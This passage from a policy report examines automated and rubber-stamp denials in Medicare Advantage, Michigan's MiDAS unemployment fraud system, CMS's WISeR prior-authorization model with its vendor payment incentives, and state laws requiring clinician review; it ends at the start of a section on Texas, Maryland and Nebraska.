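Investigators can avoid the selection problem by drawing denials at random and reading the files, whether or not anyone appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used this method on 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and doctors examined the medical records for some cases.

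Government reviewers estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. A simple random sample the size of theirs would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Some insurers had applied criteria that Medicare does not use, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documentation when the records on file were sufficient. Stays in post-acute facilities were among the most prominent types of wrongly refused care, but the 13% figure covers all services and may be too low for nursing and rehabilitation.

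According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about 6% of all denials were reversed. If 13% of all denials were wrong, as in the inspector general's sample, and every reversal corrected a wrong denial, then roughly 8% of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong. That is about a tenth of the rate among appealed denials. The estimate is rough because the sample covered one week and 15 insurers, but it suggests that people choose quite well which denials to appeal.

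The inspector general calculated that a 13% error rate would mean nearly 85,000 denials of care that met Medicare's rules in 2019. CMS agreed to all three of the office's recommendations, including clearer guidance on when insurers may use their own criteria.

Experts can read the same file and disagree about whether the care is justified. At a Humana training session in June 2020, seven reviewers considered the same request for a long-term acute care hospital, and they voted four to three to deny it. In a 2026 audit of 200 claims for inpatient rehabilitation, an independent medical reviewer hired by HHS OIG found that 158 lacked the documentation to justify the care. Representatives of the rehabilitation facilities read those 158 and put the error rate at around 20%. They explained why they defended 19 of the claims, and CMS agreed with them on 14. Because the facilities chose those 19,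 the result does not show how often the reviewer was wrong, but the audit gives some support to insurers who say that this kind of care is often poorly justified.

A random sample also cannot show how a reviewer reached a decision. If 87% of an insurer's proposed denials are correct, a doctor who signs them all without reading the files will be right 87% of the time, and one who studies every file carefully but applies the wrong criteria could do worse. The 2022 review comes closest to evidence of careless reading in the cases where insurers said documents were missing but the inspector general's doctors found enough in the file. Even in those cases, the original reviewer may have read the documents and judged them inadequate.

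To detect a rubber-stamp review, investigators would need to know who opened the file, how long they had it open, what the software had recommended and how often that reviewer rejected its recommendations. The inspector general has announced an "in-depth review of a sample of case files" to examine how insurers handle requests for post-acute care, according to TechTarget. If the office also obtains the computer logs for those cases, it could compare the denials that doctors signed within seconds with those they spent longer reviewing.

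## Michigan's unemployment benefits system: fraud findings with and without staff review

No study has compared insurers' mistaken denials with and without automation, but a rough comparison is possible for unemployment benefits in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. The system decided some cases alone, and staff took part in others. The state later re-examined both groups and reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by the system alone and 44% of those involving staff.

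### From mismatched records to seized tax refunds

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ordered the system after state auditors found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024). The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions helped the state write its request for bids, which called for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

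Several of the accused later sued, and Judge David Lawson described the process in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). A case could begin when an employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found that someone had earned wages and received benefits in the same quarter. Doing both is lawful if the person lost or found a job partway through. The agency asked employers to list earnings week by week, but if they didn't, the software divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks. If a woman received benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March, MiDAS would attribute $100 of earnings to every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had no job.

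The software then sent a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Answering "No" to the first question changed nothing, because the outcome depended on the second:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or reported for them | Fraud |
| A mistake or misunderstanding, such as reporting net pay instead of gross | Repayment, but no fraud finding |
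| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days (online) or 14 days (by mail) | Fraud |

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of records, so some people had long since stopped receiving benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. The email alerts did not mention fraud, and the agency kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned.

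After a fraud finding, the agency demanded the benefits back, with interest of 1% a month and a penalty. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380 from Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff. If people did not pay and did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. The agency's letters gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that it left more than 90% of the calls unanswered.

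### Reversals in 2016 and 2017

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's first review, which covered fraud findings made by the computer alone. The agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then reviewed cases with "some level of staff involvement" and reported interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its final figures, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from the period.

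| Results announced | Who decided | Findings re-examined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% is the better figure for the computer's findings because it covers nearly twice as many cases. If those cases include the first 22,427, as seems likely, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. But the agency's director still cited the higher figure, a 93% error rate, in a letter to the state's auditors (Dale, 2023).

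The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The accusation was still wrong in those cases, because fraud legally requires intent. The fraud penalty usually made up most of the money the agency demanded.

Altogether, the agency reversed 43,928 of the findings that nobody had appealed, or 70%, according to the business association SBAM. Only about 7% of all the fraud findings had gone through an appeal. Michigan's 70% is probably a poor guide to how many unappealed insurance denials are mistaken, since many of the accused did not know there was anything to appeal. But the Michigan case shows that people may leave most decisions unchallenged even when most are wrong.

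### Did staff make the difference?

Fraud findings that involved staff were about half as likely to be reversed as those that did not, yet the agency still reversed nearly 10,000 of them. We can't easily tell how much of the difference came from the staff, because cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Investigators may have received cases where the evidence was better or the claimant had replied.

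The way the agency conducted its review could also explain much of the gap. According to Lawson, the examiners overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. The US Department of Labor reviewed a set of fraud cases in 2015 and found that most were automatic findings against people who had not returned the questionnaire. If such findings made up 73% of the computer's group and none of the staff's, and the agency reversed all of them but only 44% of the computer's other findings, the computer's overall reversal rate would still be 85%. Staff judgment would then have made no difference in the remaining cases. This example simplifies, because the staff group did include some no-reply findings, but the true effect of staff judgment could be much smaller than the gap suggests.

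The two groups are also hard to separate. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement. By August it counted 22,589, even though the total under review had grown by more than 12,000, and it did not explain the change in either announcement. The state separately estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings, or about 10,000, could have resulted from "auto-adjudication", as plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit used the term. That is a quarter of the number the agency had attributed to the computer. The two figures probably differ partly because software and staff often handled different stages of the same case.

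### What staff could see and change

MiDAS logged who moved a case from each stage to the next, and marked its own steps "batch". In his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Judge Lawson used these entries to trace what had happened to each plaintiff.

An employee had opened three cases against Kristen Mendyk, but the system completed the decisions within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and "batch" appeared next to them. A state witness who reviewed her file still concluded that an examiner had made the decisions. If the agency classified cases the same way, some "staff involvement" may have meant only that an employee opened the case. Some automated findings may also have been right. Mendyk told the court that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake, but in a settlement with the agency she admitted fraud and agreed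 to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of what it had first demanded.

In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appeared beside every step but one. The agency had mailed her questionnaire to an address where, she said, she no longer lived, and a later notice sent there was returned. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and the following month it issued another fraud finding against her. She won a late appeal in 2017.

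Staff who decided a case used the same if-then rules as the software. Lawson wrote that these rules "mandated a finding of fraud" whenever someone failed to reply. This made the review nominal, because the reviewer was not free to disagree. CSG had recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. It is unclear whether the agency ever adopted that step.

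There is no public record of how long staff spent on each case. According to Government Technology, the agency had a backlog in September 2014, and older cases made up a third of its workload. Staff may well have been in a hurry as a result.

The reasons for the reversals suggest that the rules did more damage than haste did. Of the staff-involved findings that the agency had reversed by May 2017, 72% had relied on averaging wages over a quarter. Without those findings, the agency would have reversed only about 13% of the cases it had reviewed. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that a phone call before the decision would have prevented some of the errors.

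### The agency's explanation

Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, said she had the automatic fraud findings turned off in August 2015 because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a Labor Department official warned her that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone committed fraud. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" searching the federal rules and found no such limit. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud, but that the agency had not followed his advice.

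In March 2021, Lawson pointed to a state law that already required the agency to designate "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that MiDAS was clearly not such a representative. Judge Drozd later reasoned similarly about the medical directors in Cigna's plans.

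The agency says that only trained staff have made fraud findings since August 2015. Michigan later passed a law against findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The agency had often reversed findings that involved staff, so having staff make the findings was unlikely to be enough. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes further commitments, including obtaining wage records that show which week the person worked. Those records address the largest known source of error in the cases staff had handled.

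### Income from penalties

Michigan could demand $5,000 from someone it wrongly accused of fraudulently taking $1,000 in benefits, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a $135 test saves at most $135. Penalties and interest went into an agency fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

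An agency that profits from finding fraud has less reason to look for its own mistakes, but these figures do not show that officials set out to make money from false accusations. The fund also held penalties that people really owed, and its growth includes two years before MiDAS started. The agency also often collected nothing. By May 2017, it owed refunds in only 13% of the staff-involved cases it had reversed.

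### Due process in the Cahoo and Bauserman cases

The US and Michigan constitutions forbid the state from taking property without due process of law, which generally requires notice and a chance to be heard. The Michigan claimants could therefore argue that the process was unconstitutional, regardless of what the agency had promised them. Members of private health plans who dispute a denial usually have to rely on statutes or the terms of the plan, because these constitutional limits apply to government.

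Cahoo and four others sued in federal court in 2017. They first alleged that staff had hardly ever reviewed the fraud findings, but after seeing the evidence they argued that the review was cursory at best. Judge Lawson refused class status in December 2020 because the accused had received different notices and suffered different consequences. He thought that people the agency had found guilty of fraud solely because they didn't reply might be able to sue together, but the named plaintiffs in that group had not listed the lawsuit in their bankruptcy filings.

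He later ruled that the questionnaires had not adequately told people they were accused of fraud, and let claims proceed against Moffett-Massey, Geskey, CSG and FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS. In 2023 an appeals court ended the claims against the two officials in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw. Officials are immune from such suits unless they violate clearly established law. The four remaining plaintiffs did not lose money until months or years after the agency sent notices offering an appeal, and the majority found no earlier case that clearly prohibited this.

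The majority agreed that it makes no sense to let a computer judge a person's intent, but said it would have ruled the same way if employees had run the whole process. A dissenting judge thought a jury should decide, because the agency had found the plaintiffs guilty before they had a real chance to respond.

Grant Bauserman had more success in the state courts. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before considering his evidence. That September it declared its findings void, and it later returned his money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for due process violations. The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not decide whether the agency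 had broken the law.

Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people qualified, according to Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. That is an average of at most about $6,700 each before legal fees. An earlier ruling had limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). People who had lost a tax refund or wages before that date could not share in the settlement, even if the agency had since withdrawn the accusation. Some of them may have received refunds from the agency, which said in 2017 that it was returning $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed.

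## Federal rules for Medicare and the WISeR payment model

A Medicare Advantage member who objects to a nominal review depends mainly on regulations that CMS writes and enforces, whereas Michigan's claimants could invoke the constitution. Since 2024, those regulations have required insurers to base medical decisions on the individual patient. In January 2026, CMS brought AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in six states through a trial called WISeR, which pays private companies a share of the spending they prevent.

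### The 2023 coverage rule

CMS issued the rule in April 2023, a year after the inspector general estimated that 13% of denied requests in a sample had met Medicare's coverage rules. Since January 2024, the rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these exist. Insurers may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish them with the supporting evidence.

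When an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before it refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with expertise in a field appropriate to the service must review the decision. The earlier rule required only sufficient medical expertise. CMS did not require the reviewer to share the treating doctor's specialty, so generalists may still qualify in some cases. The practice Gail Miller described at EviCore, where a specialist in high-risk pregnancy often reviewed requests from other fields, would still be hard to reconcile with the new rule.

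The rule sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to record whether the reviewer opened the file.

### Guidance on algorithms

In a February 2024 memo answering insurers' questions about the rule, CMS said that an insurer may use an algorithm or AI to help with a coverage decision but is responsible for making sure the tool follows the rule. A tool that bases its decision on a large data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and notes does not comply.

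One of the memo's examples closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient, and can stop paying only if the patient no longer needs that level of care. CMS also barred insurers from refusing a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone.

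The word "alone" matters because an insurer that reassesses every patient can still use the prediction to decide when the reassessment happens and who has to justify a longer stay.

In November 2024, under the Biden administration, CMS proposed a regulation on AI that would have required insurers using automated systems to make sure the systems gave members equitable access to care. A related proposal would have tightened the definition of an insurer's internal criteria. The Trump administration left both out of the final rule in April 2025, and CMS said it would keep considering whether to regulate AI. The equity proposal was mainly about discrimination, so it would have done little about a doctor who signs without reading. The proposal on internal criteria might have mattered more, because it could have forced insurers to publish more of the rules built into their software.

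### Reasons, deadlines and the first statistics

A separate rule from January 2024 covers prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and, for most purposes, plans sold on the federal marketplace. It does not apply to prescription drugs. Since January 2026, insurers have had to give a specific reason for each refusal. Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven days. Medicare Advantage plans previously had 14 days for ordinary requests. The deadlines should reduce some of the waiting for patients, but they also give understaffed insurers a reason to hurry their reviewers.

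Insurers had to publish their first annual statistics by March 31, 2026. KFF used them to find that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. Archelle Georgiou, a physician and former healthcare executive, tried a similar analysis and found the information limited. In the data Georgiou could find, people appealed 7% of denials and won two-thirds of those appeals, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. At those rates, about 47 of every 1,000 denials are reversed on appeal and 930 are never appealed.

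The required figures combine all services, so they would largely hide a rise in post-acute denials like UnitedHealthcare's. Insurers must also report the average and median time between a request and a decision. A request can wait six days for a review that takes four seconds, so these times don't show how long reviewers spend on each request.

### What the rules would catch

Cigna's PxDx lawsuits concern employer plans, which these rules do not cover. A Medicare Advantage insurer that denied claims in batches on medical grounds, without anyone looking at the patients' records, would break the requirement to consider each patient's history and notes. An auditor might not notice, because the file would contain a doctor's name and a valid-looking reason. The reason might be correct under Medicare's criteria, since Medicare's own contractors accept some tests only for listed diagnoses. CMS would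 need computer logs or something like Cigna's monthly spreadsheets to prove the violation.

The prior authorization rule would not help with PxDx denials, because they came after treatment. The rule's new deadlines and published statistics do not cover such denials.

The February 2024 memo addresses length-of-stay predictions more directly. It would clearly apply to a case like Frances Walter's, in which a medical director cited the software's estimate as a reason to stop payment. But a staff target can shorten stays without appearing in any patient's record. A coordinator under pressure to meet the target can reassess the patient and describe the improvement accurately but leave out the reason for caution. The medical director then makes an individual decision based on that account. CMS has not prohibited insurers from judging staff by how closely their patients' stays match a prediction.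 The best evidence of such pressure would be performance goals and disciplinary records, which CMS would have to request separately from the case files.

CMS planned audits in 2024 to check whether insurers were following the coverage rule. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a penalty against a Medicare Advantage insurer for letting an algorithm decide or for rubber-stamping a review. Insurers may have complied, or the audits may be poorly suited to finding this kind of violation. Denial rates show little sign of a large change. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing was nearly the same in June 2024, after the rule took effect, as in 2022.

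Patients can do little if CMS does not act. Federal law overrides most state-law claims about how Medicare Advantage plans make decisions, so the members suing UnitedHealth and Humana had to rely on promises in their plan documents.

### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025, dozens of large insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, Cigna, Humana and Aetna, voluntarily pledged to simplify prior authorization. They promised to require it for fewer services, to answer more requests immediately, and to honor existing approvals for 90 days when a patient changes plans. They also promised that medical professionals would review every request they refused for clinical reasons.

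That last promise took effect immediately because the insurers said they already met it, so it was unlikely to change much. UnitedHealth says medical directors already make all its adverse decisions, and Cigna says the same of the PxDx denials. The pledge did not define what counts as a review or commit insurers to publishing how long reviewers take, and the term "medical professionals" includes people who are not doctors.

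The evidence on the other promises is mixed. The Better Medicare Alliance says plans have dropped millions of prior authorizations since 2024. But The Hertel Report says the New York Times found limited evidence that insurers were keeping their promises. It also cites an American Medical Association survey in which physicians still reported completing an average of 40 requests a week. No public data show whether the promised reviews became more thorough.

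### Prior authorization in traditional Medicare

Within days of celebrating the pledge, CMS announced new prior authorization requirements of its own. The health policy researcher Yaver calls this timing ironic in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (2026). The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs from January 2026 to the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

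WISeR applies to 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, surgery for spinal fractures, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS has a reasonable case for checking some of these. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% over two years. In the Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS also cited an earlier trial with routine ambulance rides, in which it found savings and no harm to patients' care.

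CMS assigned each state to one company. A doctor's office can send the company a request before treatment, and should normally have an answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. It can also treat the patient first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. In its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), CMS tells the companies to use "enhanced technology" together with clinicians. Software can approve a request quickly, and Jeremy Friese, who runs Oklahoma's assigned company, Humata Health, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval.

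Before the company refuses a request on medical grounds, a clinician must conduct a medical review and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. The guide doesn't specify how long the review should take or whether the clinician should see the software's conclusion first. An office can resubmit a refused request as often as it likes and ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition.

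A clinic can file a formal appeal only after it has provided the treatment without approval, submitted a claim that Medicare will certainly deny, and received the denial. A clinic that can't risk going unpaid for an operation can only resubmit its request to the company that refused it.

### How the vendors earn money

Medicare's regional contractors, which process its claims, receive payment for the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. WISeR's vendors earn money only from refusals that stand. For each one, CMS calculates:

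payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *q*

*B* is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area when a patient received the treatment. The discount *d* excludes savings the vendor cannot take credit for, and equals the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier *q* is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on a score that includes accuracy and speed.

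For a $1,000 treatment with a 5% discount, a vendor with a good score earns $237.50 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The vendor loses the payment if the office resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor approves it, or if someone wins an appeal.

Critics say the WISeR payment model rewards wrongful denials. CMS responds in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that a clinician reviews every denial, that the agency audits decisions, and that vendors must cover the cost of resubmissions, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time.

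The cost of resubmissions deters the vendor from wrongly refusing cheap treatments. Suppose a clinician's review takes 20 minutes and costs the vendor $50, while an automatic approval costs almost nothing. If the vendor wrongly refuses a request, either the office gives up, or it resubmits once and a clinician approves the request after a second review. The table gives the vendor's average gain from refusing, compared with approving at the start.

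| Share of offices that give up | $1,000 treatment | $5,000 treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$71 | $24 |
| 50% | $44 | $519 |
| 90% | $159 | $1,014 |

For a $1,000 treatment, the vendor loses money on mistaken refusals unless about 35% of offices give up, but for a $5,000 treatment the threshold is 8%. CMS's argument therefore holds reasonably well for cheap injections that doctors persist in requesting, and poorly for expensive procedures. A clinician who signs the first refusal without reading the file saves the vendor about $50 more per case, so nominal review is profitable here too. An insurer has a stronger incentive in one respect, because it keeps the full price of the care it refuses, while a WISeR vendor gets at most a quarter.

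The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, notes that a low score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that fell from the best score to the worst would still earn more if its extra refusals increased its payments before the cut by more than 11%. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a vendor, and those threats are probably stronger deterrents.

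CMS says that a vendor receives one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the provider resubmits the request. But its guide treats a request made 120 days or more after the first decision as new. So a vendor that wrongly refused a treatment in January could keep its payment even if it approved the same treatment for that patient in June, and could apparently earn a second payment if it refused again.

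### Delays and denials in the first months

About a month before WISeR launched, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The records that EFF obtained include this warning and status reports on the other vendors. In January, many requests went unanswered for more than three days, and one report lists a request that had waited 83 days.

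Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more than it approved. The 12% denial rate in Medicare Advantage is a poor comparison because it covers every kind of service, while CMS chose the WISeR treatments for being prone to misuse. Many early denials may also have been for incomplete paperwork. Still, a vendor that denies most requests needs a lot of clinicians' time to review each denial properly, and the released figures do not show how much time Virtix's clinicians spent.

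Some doctors suspect that software wrote the refusals and nobody checked them. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that the vendor refused a patient's spinal surgery, citing numbness, although he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the mid-back. A clinician who compared either refusal with the request should have caught the mistake. A careless person could also have made these mistakes without software, and Friese said he had not heard of the AI inventing information.

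In Washington, 16 hospitals surveyed in April said patients who used to have these procedures within about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for epidural injections earlier in the year. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only during the first trip that he needed approval. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a Senate hearing that waits of weeks were unacceptable, according to Healthcare Dive.

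### Fewer treatments

The first study of WISeR's effects, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarizes the results:

| Treatment | Change, January–March 2026 | Change, April–June 2026 | Both quarters |
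|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −21% | −9% | −15% |
| Other WISeR services | −21% | −18% | About −20% |

Use did not fall for services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did, so prior authorization probably caused the decline among the included services. The comparison doesn't show whether vendors refused the missing treatments, doctors stopped asking for them, or patients were still waiting. Some of the recovery in the second quarter may be injections that patients should have had in the first.

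The researchers could not tell whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary. If it was mostly wasteful, WISeR is working as intended, though perhaps with a lot of paperwork. Michael Barnett, a physician and co-author, suggested in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors were adapting quickly and that the extra work might change relatively little about who gets care. Determining whether the missed care was necessary would require re-examining a random sample of refusals, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage in 2022. CMS says it regularly audits vendors' decisions, but no error rate from those audits appears to be public.

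### Warnings from CMS, and Congress's response

CMS has at least confronted WISeR vendors in writing. Between January and March it sent letters to four of the six, which Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes:

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
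| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None released |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after an extension | None released |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed the deadlines for a correction plan. Most of the complaints concern lateness and missing letters, which are easy to detect from outside. Only the letter to Virtix includes complaints about the denials themselves. No vendor appears to have lost its contract.

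The agency has also begun to exempt doctors with good records. An office qualifies if it submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and the vendor approves 90% of them. Vendors may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) sets it at 80%. Exemptions spare careful doctors the paperwork and could leave clinicians more time for doubtful cases.

In May 2026 the GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services had argued that its notice was only guidance. In its decision, which Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Congressional Record, the GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors, because Medicare's regional contractors still issue the approvals and denials but must follow the vendors' conclusions. Contractors that deny claims under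 WISeR are therefore also approving decisions made by others, but here the rules openly require it.

The decision let Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, seek repeal through a special procedure for overturning agency rules. In July, the Senate declined, 46 to 50 along party lines, to take up his resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would bar federal spending on WISeR, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the program running.

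That law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so WISeR's opponents may soon have another chance to cut off its funding. CMS told KFF Health News in June that it was not considering changes to the list of treatments. A June 2025 CMS planning document obtained by EFF had raised the possibility of adding MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances. Delaying these by several weeks would do far more harm than the same delay does to most patients waiting for an injection.

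## State laws that require a clinician to make the denial

CMS's rules protect people in Medicare. People who buy their own insurance, or whose employers buy it for them, depend largely on state law for similar protection. More than a dozen states now have laws on the use of software in coverage decisions, and nearly all require a clinician to make or approve a denial on medical grounds.

Few of them define what the clinician must do before signing. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this criticism in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, adding that people tend to grow lazy and accept whatever a computer suggests. The earlier cases suggest four tests for such a law:

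- Does it forbid signing denials in batches?
- Does it require the reviewer to open the patient's record?
- Does it limit speed quotas, or pay tied to denials?
- Does it give regulators logs of review time?

### California's SB 1120

The PxDx plaintiffs in California rely on an older state rule that only a licensed clinician may deny care on medical grounds. SB 1120, which the state's medical association sponsored, added rules on software that took effect in January 2025.

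*California SB 1120* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. That wording would cover Cigna's PxDx system even if Cigna is right that it is not AI. The law applies to reviews before, during and after treatment, so it also protects patients who have already had a cheap test.

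A clinician competent in the specific medical issues must make the decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. Nobody could do all that in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's best argument would be that a patient's history is not "applicable" to a routine vitamin D test and that the diagnosis code describes the circumstances well enough. That argument might work for a healthy patient's screening test, but it would be much weaker for Nick van Terheyden, who had bone pain.

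SB 1120 also requires the software to take account of the patient's history and circumstances, and bars it from relying "solely on a group dataset". A length-of-stay predictor like nH Predict might comply, because it compares the patient's own details with a database. The law does not stop a tool from recommending a denial or a doctor from seeing that recommendation before opening the file.

The Department of Managed Health Care and the state's insurance commissioner enforce the law, each for the insurers it regulates. Both can inspect the software and fine an insurer for each failure, and the department must cover compliance in its periodic onsite surveys. But SB 1120 sets no limit on quotas and does not require insurers to record how long a review takes. Inspectors could learn from the software what it recommended, but not whether the doctor read anything afterwards.

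A written denial sent to a doctor's office must also give the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible, which may discourage batch signing more than the inspections do. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. If 1% of those denials had led to a call, she would have had 600 calls to answer.

### Individual review in Arizona

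The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires a medical director to "individually review" each medical necessity denial of a claim or prior authorization request before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source".

This is the clearest rule against what Cigna's doctors allegedly did. A doctor could perhaps still sign 50 denials with one click, but only after considering each of them. "Any other source" also includes a nurse, so the law would apply to the "click and close" practice that Debby Day described, in which doctors pasted in a nurse's wording.

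The law does not explicitly require the director to open the patient's record, so an insurer could argue that reviewing "the denial" means reviewing only the codes and the draft letter. But state law already required the medical director who made a denial to sign it (Arizona Legislature, 2025), so the new law would add almost nothing if a signature were enough. It is also hard to exercise independent medical judgment without any information about the patient.

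An earlier version of the bill would have banned the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds and made it "unprofessional conduct" for a clinician to deny one without individual review, according to the Arizona Legislature's House text. The conduct provision might have made doctors more reluctant to sign denials quickly than a fine on their employer would. Legislators dropped both provisions, and the final law contains no penalty of its own.

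It does not mention AI either, although the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* describes it as one of the first US laws to stop insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That describes its effect fairly, because the medical director has to make the decision regardless of where the recommendation came from.

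### Texas, Maryland and Nebraska

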